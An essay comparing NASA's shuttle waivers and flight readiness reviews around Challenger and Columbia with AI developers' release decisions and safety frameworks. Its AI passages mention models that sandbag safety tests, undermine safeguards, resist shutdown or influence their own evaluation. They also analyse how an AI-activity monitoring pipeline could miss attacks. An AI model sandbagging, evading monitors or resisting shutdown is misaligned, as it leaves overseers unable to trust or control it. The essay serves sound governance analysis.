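# Launch waivers and flight readiness reviews at NASA compared with release decisions at AI developers

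## Clearing a shuttle to fly and an AI model for release

The space shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Everyone aboard died on two of them, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. Before every flight, NASA and its contractors certified in writing that each part of the vehicle was ready. If a part did not meet requirements, an official could sign a waiver that let it fly anyway. This process did not prevent either accident, but its records later helped investigators work out who had known what.

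Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models now make a decision similar to clearing a shuttle to fly. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards, and then decide whether to release it. Like NASA, they produce documents during the process.

### The two accidents

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because a joint leaked in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the booster motors, each of which was a stack of steel cases. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases against burning gas, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the pressure bent the metal and opened the gap between the cases, so the rings had to spring out fast enough to keep it sealed. Rubber springs back more slowly when cold. In Thiokol's 1985 bench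 tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. The joints were at 31°F on the morning of the launch; the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the problem to a faulty joint design that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise, then failed to fix, and finally treated as an acceptable risk. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, later argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately re-examined how it assessed risk.

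On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing. The crew spent 16 days in orbit with a breach in the wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered through the breach and destroyed the wing from inside. By the time data showing a problem reached Mission Control, the damage was beyond recovery, according to the investigators' findings as published by Spaceflight Now. Managers had believed that foam could not hurt the orbiter. Investigators tested that belief by firing a chunk of foam at a mock-up of the wing edge, and Spaceflight Now reported that it left a hole 16 inches by 17. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and that most missions had shed foam on the way up.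 In its summary, which Spaceflight Now also published, the board gave as much weight to NASA's budgets, compromises and shifting priorities as to the foam.

Both hazards had been in NASA's own records for years. Understanding how NASA could keep flying with them despite having so many reviewers requires knowing who reported to whom and what the paperwork meant.

### The four management levels

The shuttle programme ran on four tiers, which NASA numbered from the top. In January 1986 they looked like this for the boosters:

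| Level | Where | Main work | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | NASA headquarters, Washington | Policy, top-level requirements, overall budget | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight |
| II | Programme office, Johnson Space Center, Houston | Managing the whole system and fitting its elements together | Arnold Aldrich, programme manager |
| III | Project offices at the NASA centres | One element each; Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had the engines, tank and boosters | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager |
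| IV | Contractors | Detailed design and manufacture | Joseph Kilminster, vice-president at Morton Thiokol |

Before each flight, certificates of readiness went up through these levels, from the contractor to headquarters, in a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. A board at one level could approve an engineering change without sending it higher if the change stayed within the board's budget and did not affect a requirement that a higher level controlled.

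Project managers at Level III also answered to the programme for their piece of the shuttle and to the director of their own centre for everything else. A problem could therefore be kept within a centre. The Presidential Commission was troubled that Marshall's managers seemed to habitually contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. After Challenger, NASA moved the programme director from Houston to headquarters.

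### Criticality ratings

NASA's engineers rated each item of shuttle hardware by the worst thing that could happen if it failed. Criticality 1 meant loss of life or of the vehicle. Criticality 1R, with the R for "redundant", meant the same loss could happen only if a backup failed too. Criticality 2 and 2R were the equivalent ratings for loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered all other shuttle hardware. Ground equipment had separate ratings. The ratings described only the consequences of a failure, so a part that might fail once in ten flights and a part that might fail once in a million could both be Criticality 1.

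The booster joint shows how much the R could matter. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R because it had two O-rings. But in the Critical Items List, its register of such parts and the reasons for flying them, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify the second ring as a backup once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. Above that pressure, the metal bent enough to relieve the compression on the second ring. After more tests, Marshall changed the rating to 1 on 17 December 1982. When the Presidential Commission later asked Aldrich about the 1980 wording, he said he would call it a 1.

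Even after the change, the managers who approved it mostly thought the joint had a dependable backup. Glynn Lunney, Aldrich's predecessor at Level II, testified that he had still assumed there would be two working seals most of the time, with the second one missing only when the dimensions of the parts happened to add up badly. The revised entry left out that qualification, so anyone reading the list in 1983 would have learned that the joint had no dependable backup without learning that the managers mostly believed otherwise.

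### Requirements, deviations and waivers

A requirement is a rule that a design or operation has to meet. NASA's general safety directive, *NPR 8715.3E*, obliges projects to comply with every requirement unless someone formally grants relief. It treats requests for relief as a normal part of setting proper requirements, which is sensible because a rule written for a whole fleet will not suit every part.

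Relief from a requirement is called a deviation or a waiver, depending on when it is granted. NASA's software engineering guidance defines a deviation as a documented release from a requirement before it comes under configuration control at the level that must carry it out. A waiver is the same kind of release granted after that point, when the requirement binds the project and only a formal decision can change its text.

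Those are present-day definitions, and people in the 1980s used "waiver" more loosely. The word has two uses in the Challenger record, and confusing them makes the events very hard to follow.

One kind of waiver is a standing exemption from a design requirement. Under the programme's top-level requirements of 1977, flight subsystems, apart from a few such as the main structure, had to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. The joint broke this rule once Marshall had re-rated it as Criticality 1. NASA waived the rule for the joint instead of redesigning the joint or changing the rule. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle mission. Aldrich and another official told the Presidential Commission that he approved it so that this mission could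 fly, but Weeks denied any connection.

Such exemptions were common. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that 617 Criticality 1 items had waivers from the requirement for a backup, and that another 131, mostly large structures such as wings, were exempt because they could not have one. The safety director at Johnson said the long list showed how thorough NASA's precautions were. He may have been right, but a waiver shared by more than four-fifths of the most dangerous items was a poor warning, and an official signing one more had little reason to pause over it.

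People also used "waiver" for the lifting of a launch constraint, a formal entry requiring that an open problem be resolved, or its acceptance justified, before the next flight. In July 1985 Mulloy placed such a constraint on the boosters because of O-ring damage, then lifted it for one flight after another. The important difference between the two kinds of waiver is who knew of them. Headquarters signed the standing exemption of 1983, but the 1985 waivers stayed at Level III, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of them when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

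NASA later rescinded at least some of the old exemptions. The section on deviations and waivers in its *Shuttle Master Verification Plan* (1993) lists only those then in force. NASA had rescinded the ones it approved before the Challenger accident but kept them in an appendix for historical purposes.

### What it means to release an AI model

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. "Release" can mean several levels of access, and a single model may pass through most of them. It usually begins with internal use, when the company's own staff use the model for code or research. Chosen customers or testers then get limited access. With public access, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, tighten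 the safeguards, or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights for other people to copy and alter. Those copies cannot be recalled.

A shuttle launch became irreversible at a moment that everyone in the programme knew in advance. AI release has no such moment, except perhaps the publication of weights. This affects the record as well as the risk, because people may be using a model well before its developer has published anything about it. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay posted online in 2026, gives the example of a data leak in March of that year, which revealed that Anthropic already had a new model in early-access testing. The company described the model as a "step change" in capability.

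Developers have written rules for these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies on dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require and who decides. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023; OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to somebody with modest training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests the model and, if it reaches the threshold or the tests cannot rule that out, adds protections against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic groups its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, and it first applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

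NASA's criticality rating and an AI developer's threshold both sort hazards by severity, but the rating described what would happen if a part broke, while the threshold describes what a model can do when it works.

Developers normally release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be frank. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software evaluating that same model. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could influence its own measurement this way.

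### Comparing the two

The 2026 essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* compares AI release with both Apollo and Challenger, and uses that disclosure as its main evidence. It takes the term "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger. The term describes how each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next damaged ring look safer. The essay finds the same pattern in AI, where a developer notes a weakness in its testing, releases the model, sees no disaster, and worries less next time. It proposes remedies including a body with real power to halt progress and at least sixty business days for outside evaluators to examine a model. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least twenty.

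The essay oversimplifies in places. It praises Apollo for skipping no step, yet NASA sent Apollo 8 around the moon before any crew had flown the lunar module, because the module was running late. The essay also likens Thiokol's engineers, who were overruled after recommending against a particular launch, to the safety researchers whose concerns appear in Anthropic's system cards. But a concern printed in a system card is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic opposed the release. The essay also states that nobody independently checked the evaluation software that Claude had worked on, but its only evidence is the card. The claim may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether no check took place or the company left it out of the card.

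Outsiders could examine NASA's launch decisions more easily than they can examine AI developers' release decisions, because NASA is a public agency and the developers are companies. A president could appoint a commission to question managers at NASA and Thiokol and publish their answers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went further and printed the signed endorsements of flight readiness along with transcripts of ten public hearings, according to the contents list in its *Report Volume IV* (2003). Thiokol was a company too, but its customer was the government, so its certificates ended up in government files. An AI developer mostly certifies its models to itself. Regulators and courts can demand some of its papers, and the EU's AI Act legally requires evaluation, but much of what the public sees is what the company decided to publish.

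For any step in either process, whether a hazard list, an exception or a final signature, it helps to ask what is recorded, who records it and who else can check it.

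## Lists of what can fail

NASA's engineers identified dangers to the shuttle by starting with its individual parts, using a method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part, they asked how it could fail, what could cause the failure, and how the failure would affect the element it belonged to (a booster, say), the whole vehicle and the mission. They looked for possible failures in the part's function, design and manufacture. The worst potential failures went into the Critical Items List, along with NASA's argument for flying each part, which it called a "rationale for retention".

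A NASA practice guide, *Identification, Control and Management of Critical Items Lists*, lists flight rules, special crew training and emergency spacewalks as possible grounds for a rationale. NASA also expected engineers to use the list of critical items to decide which tests and inspections mattered most. But a NASA team, whose report the Presidential Commission published as an appendix, found that Thiokol had temporarily dropped the mandatory inspection points for its O-rings. The second O-ring in the joint suspected of destroying Challenger went through the factory during that period. The team reported this as a lapse in quality control, not as a cause of the accident.

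An FMEA mostly considers failures one at a time, and its ground rules exclude combinations of unrelated failures. NASA therefore also ran a hazard analysis, which started with a possible accident and worked back to the events and human errors that could cause it. Engineers then marked each hazard as controlled or as an accepted risk.

### The booster joint's entry

The joint's revised entry of December 1982, which dropped the R, shows what the fields contained:

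| Field | Booster joint |
|---|---|
| Criticality | 1 |
| Failure mode and causes | A leak between cases, because both O-rings fail, or because the primary ring and the seal on the leak-check port fail |
| Note | The primary ring is a single point of failure, since the secondary ring may not seal once pressure has bent the joint |
| Effect | Loss of mission, vehicle and crew, as hot gas burns through the metal and the case probably bursts |
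| Rationale for retention | The Titan III rocket has a similar joint with one ring; both rings work at the first moment of pressure; tests show that the primary ring can seal the gap that opens later |

The entry is slightly inconsistent. Its line on failure modes describes pairs of seals failing, as an engineer would write for a 1R item, and only the note explains why one failure is enough. According to the rationale, as the Presidential Commission quoted it, the second ring might lose compression "in some cases". This is the closest the entry comes to expressing the managers' belief that the backup would usually work.

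The change came years after Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, concluded in 1977 and 1978 that the second O-ring stopped being a backup as the joint bent. Marshall's management accepted this only in 1982, after more tests of the O-rings and of a new lightweight case.

Much of the argument for flying the joint rested on a weak comparison with the Titan. On the Titan, the insulation of one case pressed tightly against the insulation of the next, so the O-ring did not have to withstand most of the pressure. Thiokol's joint had only putty there. It was also longer and bent more easily, and its O-rings were made of sections glued together, while each Titan ring was moulded in one piece. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, reminded Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but he thought the shuttle's joint was more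 likely to fail.

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the justification for flying on a single working ring. He cited the Titan, leak tests, pressure tests and test firings. He also cited a test in which the joint had moved only 0.030 inch, which he took as a sign that the second ring would stay in place. That reading undercut the new rating, and he later told a Commission interviewer that he had hoped the data would get the R restored. The Commission's summary of his evidence includes no shuttle flights, although hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch on the second mission, a year earlier. That was the worst erosion ever found on a primary ring in this type of joint, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system in 1982.

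Under the new rating, the joint no longer met the programme's fail-safe rule, so the change then needed approval in Houston. Lunney, at Level II, obtained written agreement from some of the organisations at Johnson and approved the change after a telephone call with Mulloy. He did not convene the Program Requirements Control Board, the formal body for such decisions, though its representatives signed the waiver. Weeks then signed it at headquarters in March 1983.

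Weeks told the Commission that he had relied on a 1980 review of the propulsion system, and that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of their least worrying items. The review was a poor basis for the waiver. In May 1980 the reviewers had called the evidence for the joint "inadequate to provide operational program reliability" and asked for further tests, including one with an O-ring removed. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough, and the reviewers accepted the motor that September. The review and the acceptance both predated the 1982 tests that led NASA to remove the R, for redundancy, from the joint's criticality rating.

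Papers tracking O-ring damage at Marshall and Thiokol still rated the joint 1R long after the rating had changed. Some Thiokol engineers and officials said that nobody had told them of the change. The Presidential Commission checked the signatures and distribution lists, found that Thiokol's operations manager at Marshall had signed, and concluded that the company had apparently received copies and taken part. The Commission could use the paperwork to check people's memories three years later, but the paperwork had not ensured that the two organisations used the same rating for the joint.

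### More than 3,000 waivers

By the time of the Columbia accident the list held 5,396 entries, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Of these, 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. More than 36 per cent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

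The board treated the number of items and waivers as a sign that risk had grown, which is questionable because a more thorough analysis also produces a longer list, and a part can be both indispensable and very reliable. The age of the waivers is better evidence. A justification written in 1992 could reflect only what engineers knew then, and for more than a third of the waivers nobody had checked whether the justification still held. Checking was also hard, because only the most expert users could make much use of the waiver section of NASA's problem database.

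The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted a 1988 review of NASA's risk management, which found that the rationales seemed biased toward proving a design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. The review also found no independent, detailed assessment of the rationales. McIntosh's paper fits that description fairly well, because he wrote the case for keeping the joint while working for the company that made it.

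The shuttle's heat shield was on the Critical Items List, and a separate hazard report covered debris strikes, but the Columbia investigation board judged that report useless for making decisions. From 2001 the programme no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole, and Boeing analysed hazards one subsystem at a time. That method is badly suited to finding interactions between subsystems, such as the one in the Columbia accident, where a piece of foam from the fuel tank broke a piece of the orbiter.

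### What AI developers list

AI developers usually begin with the harm and work back to the model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main list has three "Tracked Categories", each with two capability thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of one without human help |
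| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

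At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls and, for the first two categories, safeguards against misuse before outside release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

To qualify as one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The measurability requirement departs most from NASA's practice. NASA rated a shuttle part Criticality 1 because of what its failure would do, whether or not anyone could test for the failure, while OpenAI can leave a danger out of the Tracked Categories because nobody yet has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a second list, "Research Categories",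 which includes a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

The rule means that OpenAI's main list partly reflects the state of the company's testing. There is a reasonable argument for the rule, since a threshold that no one can measure can't trigger anything, and OpenAI does attach responses to its Research Categories.

OpenAI now has another list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. It covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older *Preparedness Framework* uses. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation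 of its approach. Nuclear weapons are therefore a research topic in the older framework and part of a regulated category in the newer one. The booster joint also had two ratings in different papers, but that was a mistake, whereas OpenAI explains that its two documents use different definitions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that does AI research. Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models in periodic Risk Reports, separate from its system cards. These reports are closer in scope to NASA's hazard analyses than to its Critical Items List.

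A short list can be updated quickly when evidence about a hazard changes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Marshall, by contrast, took more than four years to turn Ray's finding into a new rating.

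### Components, failure modes and reasons to release

A shuttle engineer could check the Critical Items List against the drawings to find parts that nobody had analysed. An AI model's weights don't divide into parts with assigned jobs, so its developer has no similar inventory to work through and no simple way to tell that a category of failure is missing.

The safeguards around the model are more like shuttle hardware, because people designed them piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page human teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish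 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

An engineer could write this up in NASA's format. The component is the classifier, the failure mode is that it misses an attack, and the effect is that investigators never see the attack, because they examine only what the classifier passes on. By OpenAI's description, the later stages do not back up the first one, so the monitoring system alone would not qualify for the R that marks redundancy. OpenAI has other layers, and says it designed its network controls so that one compromised workload cannot reach the internet by itself, which is very close to the shuttle's fail-safe rule.

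Failure modes are harder to identify in the model itself, because a model that someone uses to plan an attack may be working exactly as built. Misalignment fits a list of failure modes better, and two of OpenAI's Research Categories read like entries on one: "undermining safeguards", which includes planting flaws in the safeguards' code, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. Sandbagging would make the evidence for every other entry on the list unreliable. It has no good counterpart in the booster. Thiokol's tests could mislead because engineers had set them up unrealistically, but being tested did not change how an O-ring behaved.

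NASA's rationales were also supposed to take account of past failures. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing material that could be used this way. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a scheme for tracking and disclosing misalignment, and OpenAI also released six reports that month on model behaviour from the previous six months.

The rationale for retention has the clearest equivalent at AI developers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, with exceptions such as when it plans to release a stronger model within a month. On paper, this rule is better than the one that let NASA's waivers stand for a decade.

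It's less clear that such a rule would have saved Challenger. In 1982 and 1983 the engineers analysed how the joint's geometry affected the second ring, but did not consider how cold affected the rubber. If NASA had asked them to list the conditions that would void their argument, they might well have left out temperature. The motor's specification included a range of 40 to 90°F, but this applied to the average temperature of the propellant, not to the joints.

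NASA wrote a rationale for each failure mode and carried it from flight to flight, whereas OpenAI writes a justification for each model. Each new model gets a fresh argument, but a single hazard is harder to follow over time because a reader has to compare the reports on successive models to work out what changed. Outsiders may not be able to do this, since OpenAI promises to publish "details" of its assessments but does not commit to publishing the whole justification.

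### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much AI developers' frameworks commit them to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

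Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so the low scores aren't entirely due to an impossible standard.

The median score for identifying risks was 16 per cent. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent for its process for discovering new kinds of risk, as one would expect when lists start from known harms and there is no inventory to check them against. Only Meta and xAI stood out for describing concrete scenarios of how a harm might occur, and no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

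The scores cover only the frameworks, not system cards or internal practice, so a company with good practices but a thin framework would do badly. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could gain marks for defining a threshold that was too high to catch anything. Rankings also vary with the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that finished third.

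The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and did not rescore the policy after the company replaced that version in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also came after the scoring. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* because it needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

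## The 1985 booster launch constraint and its waivers

Besides the Critical Items List, Marshall kept reports on parts that had problems in flight, and a serious problem could become a launch constraint. According to Mulloy, one such constraint was still in force on the morning Challenger launched. It concerned a different joint from the one that failed, and Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed.

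### A ring that never sealed

On 25 June 1985, Thiokol took apart and inspected the left booster's nozzle joint from STS 51-B, a shuttle mission launched on 29 April. Nozzle joints, which connected a booster's motor case to its nozzle, had two O-rings and a layer of putty, much like the joint that failed on Challenger. The Challenger joint was a field joint, meaning crews assembled it at the launch site.

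The nozzle joint's primary ring had lost 0.171 inch of rubber and had never sealed, according to *An Accident Rooted in History* by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The secondary ring had held but lost 0.032 inch. For scale, the rings in the field joints were about 0.28 inch thick.

Thiokol and Marshall had been telling flight reviews that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a primary ring, and a newer analysis had lowered that maximum to 0.070 inch. Both figures assumed that the ring would seal. If it seals, a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty burns the ring only until the small space in front of the ring fills up. If it doesn't, the gas has a second space to fill and keeps flowing around the ring, so it does far more damage.

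Mulloy defended the analysis when the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned him at its last hearing, on 2 May. He called it "absolutely correct" for a ring that seals, then withdrew the adjective when Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, objected. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the model was an average line through scattered data, some of it a factor of two above or below the line. Mulloy said he had not known that.

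Thiokol traced the failure to the leak check. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings and watched for a loss of pressure. They had tested 51-B's nozzle joint at 100 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure the putty alone might hold, so a faulty primary ring could have passed. In bench tests, the putty never held 150 psi for the required ten minutes, so Thiokol added a 50 psi margin and chose 200 psi, the pressure NASA already used for field joints.

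### Setting and lifting the constraint

Marshall logged the nozzle problem on 10 July 1985 as record A09288 and made it a launch constraint on the next flight, 51-F, and those after it. Mulloy testified that imposing the constraint was his decision.

Marshall had defined "launch constraint" in a September 1980 memo. An open problem rated Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a constraint until engineers had established a way to stop it recurring, or until there was sufficient reason, such as a different configuration, "to conclude that this problem will not occur" on the vehicle about to fly. This strict standard did not let a manager clear a problem that might well recur on the grounds that the shuttle could survive it.

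The procedure for lifting a constraint was less strict. Marshall's quality staff flagged each open problem at the readiness reviews. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project under Mulloy, presented the reasons for flying, and Mulloy accepted or rejected them. Wear or a colleague in his office then initialled the record. The copy that the Commission received had a handwritten note that the project manager could lift the constraint. When Rogers suggested that Mulloy both imposed and lifted the constraint, Mulloy agreed.

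He lifted it for six flights in a row, and testified that he also waived it for Challenger. Inspectors later found the following damage:

| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature | Nozzle joints | Field joints | Waiver on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | 81°F | Gas path through the putty; heat on one primary ring | None | Yes |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | 76°F | One primary ring eroded in two places | None | Yes |
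| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | 79°F | None | None | Yes |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | 75°F | One primary ring eroded | Gas past the primary ring in two joints | Yes |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | 76°F | Two primary rings eroded; gas past one of them | None | Yes |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | 58°F | One primary ring eroded; gas past another | One primary ring eroded | Yes |
| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | 31°F | Vehicle lost | Joint failed | No |

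The Commission says in its text that gas also got past a nozzle O-ring on 51-F, but its chart of O-ring damage, which the table follows, lists only heat on the ring.

Rogers complained that Mulloy had only waived the constraint. Mulloy objected, with some justification, that engineers had run new tests and extended the model to cover a primary ring that never seals. The extended model predicted that the secondary ring would then lose at most 0.075 inch, and in tests a ring had still sealed after losing 0.125 inch. He also said that the 200 psi check ensured that the primary ring was good to begin with. The argument in the passage he read out from the 51-F entry was slightly different. It relied on a 100 psi check that confirmed the seating of the secondary ring, and did not mention the 200 psi check of the primary.

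The higher pressure was a doubtful fix because testing the ring properly required blowing air through the putty, and holes in the putty let hot gas reach the ring in flight. Mulloy agreed that such holes were the main cause of erosion and that the leak check made some of them. By Keel's count, the nozzle joints had problems on one in eight flights with a 50 psi check, five in eight at 100 psi and seven in eight at 200 psi. NASA had already used 200 psi on the nozzle joints of 51-D and 51-G, the flights just before and after 51-B, and both came back with eroded rings.

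Mulloy answered that nobody could draw conclusions from pressure alone, because the type of putty, the way workers applied it and the roundness of the reused cases had also changed. Wear said that engineers at Marshall and Thiokol had tried and failed to separate these factors. That is a fair defence of the leak check, which did serve a purpose, but a poor reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the next flight.

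### Who knew about it

NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but it did not. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Presidential Commission, asked Mulloy whether he had ever said at the higher reviews that he had waived a constraint on the nozzle joint. He said he had surely raised the recurring concern, but not in those words. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for any flight readiness review.

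Headquarters did know about the damage. One of its engineers was in Utah when Thiokol discovered it, and a memo reached Weeks three days later. The Level I review for 51-F on 2 July included an analysis of the failure, although the presentation did not mention that the erosion was more than twice the predicted maximum. The Commission also noted that this review did not list the constraint. Marshall did not log the constraint until eight days later, which explains that omission but not why the constraint went unmentioned before the next five flights.

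Aldrich, at Level II, should have had another warning, because each project had to log its flight anomalies and send them to his office for formal closure. He testified that he had gone back through the booster project's reports and found that it had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. Mulloy told the Commission that erosion "was treated as an anomaly". Both men may have been right if Marshall tracked the erosion in its own system and never reported it to Aldrich's office.

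Thiokol's staff were also unclear about the constraint. At the May hearing, a member of the Commission asked five of them whether they had known that Mulloy was formally waiving a constraint before each flight, and all five said no. Yet one of the five, Allan McDonald, who ran the motor project at Thiokol, had cited record A09288 by number in a December letter. He may well have quoted the number without noticing the entry about launch constraints, because he and his colleagues already assumed that every case of erosion had to be explained before the next flight.

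### The joint without a constraint

Marshall had opened a separate record for erosion in the field joints in February 1984, after STS 41-B. The record listed "none" under "launch constraints". According to a March 1984 entry, the problem was not a constraint because, although some erosion was possible on future flights, a ring could still seal with slightly more damage than the predicted maximum.

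That reasoning contradicts the 1980 memo. The field joint was Criticality 1 and the problem was open, so the expectation that it might happen again should have made it a constraint. A Marshall summary states that the 1985 constraint covered all O-ring anomalies, but the version the Commission had was a revision from March 1986, after the accident.

Ride asked why Mulloy had not put a constraint on the field joint at the same time as the nozzle joint. Mulloy said he hadn't really thought about it, but that a burned secondary ring was new, whereas the primary rings in the field joints had always sealed despite some erosion. Ride replied that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it should have been suspect for the field joint too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the 200 psi check.

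This left the constraint on the nozzle joint, which McDonald testified had a much better secondary seal than the field joint. He said Thiokol's engineers all felt they would be "in bad trouble" if the same failure occurred in a field joint. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters on the whole seal problem. They identified the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical issue, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Presidential Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but nobody used it to extend the constraint to the field joint.

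### Marked as closed

In a telephone meeting in December 1985, Marshall staff asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, because Marshall wanted fewer old problems on its list. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who worked on the seals, supplied 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including tests that Thiokol still planned to run. On 10 December, McDonald sent Wear the request to close them, in a letter that said they would not be resolved for some time.

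Rogers asked Russell why he had proposed closing a problem he was still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. His colleagues explained that a task force was already working on the seals and that the flight reviews would still cover them. Boisjoly described the change as simple bookkeeping, and McDonald said the monthly list had become so thick that nobody paid attention to it. Joseph Sutter, a Commission member from Boeing, was unconvinced and asked why they hadn't left such a critical item on the list to bother everyone.

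Wear and Mulloy testified that they had rejected the request. Wear valued the list because it let the quality staff double-check his project. But he never replied to McDonald's letter. In a separate letter to Thiokol on 24 December, he complained that the company had 20 open problems and had closed only one in six months. He told the Commission that he had wanted Thiokol to solve its problems faster, but a contractor could easily have read the letter as a request to close more of them.

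The tracking system's staff had recorded Thiokol's request on 18 December as "contractor closure received". On 23 January 1986 they recorded the problem as considered closed, and did the same in the field-joint record. Mulloy and Wear called these entries errors. They said the quality staff did not raise the nozzle problem at the reviews for Challenger because the system showed it as closed, which is why that flight has no initialled waiver.

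Only the December entry can account for this, because the last formal readiness review for Challenger took place on 15 January, eight days before the second entry. So the explanation holds only if the quality staff treated the problem as already closed because of a note that the contractor wanted it closed.

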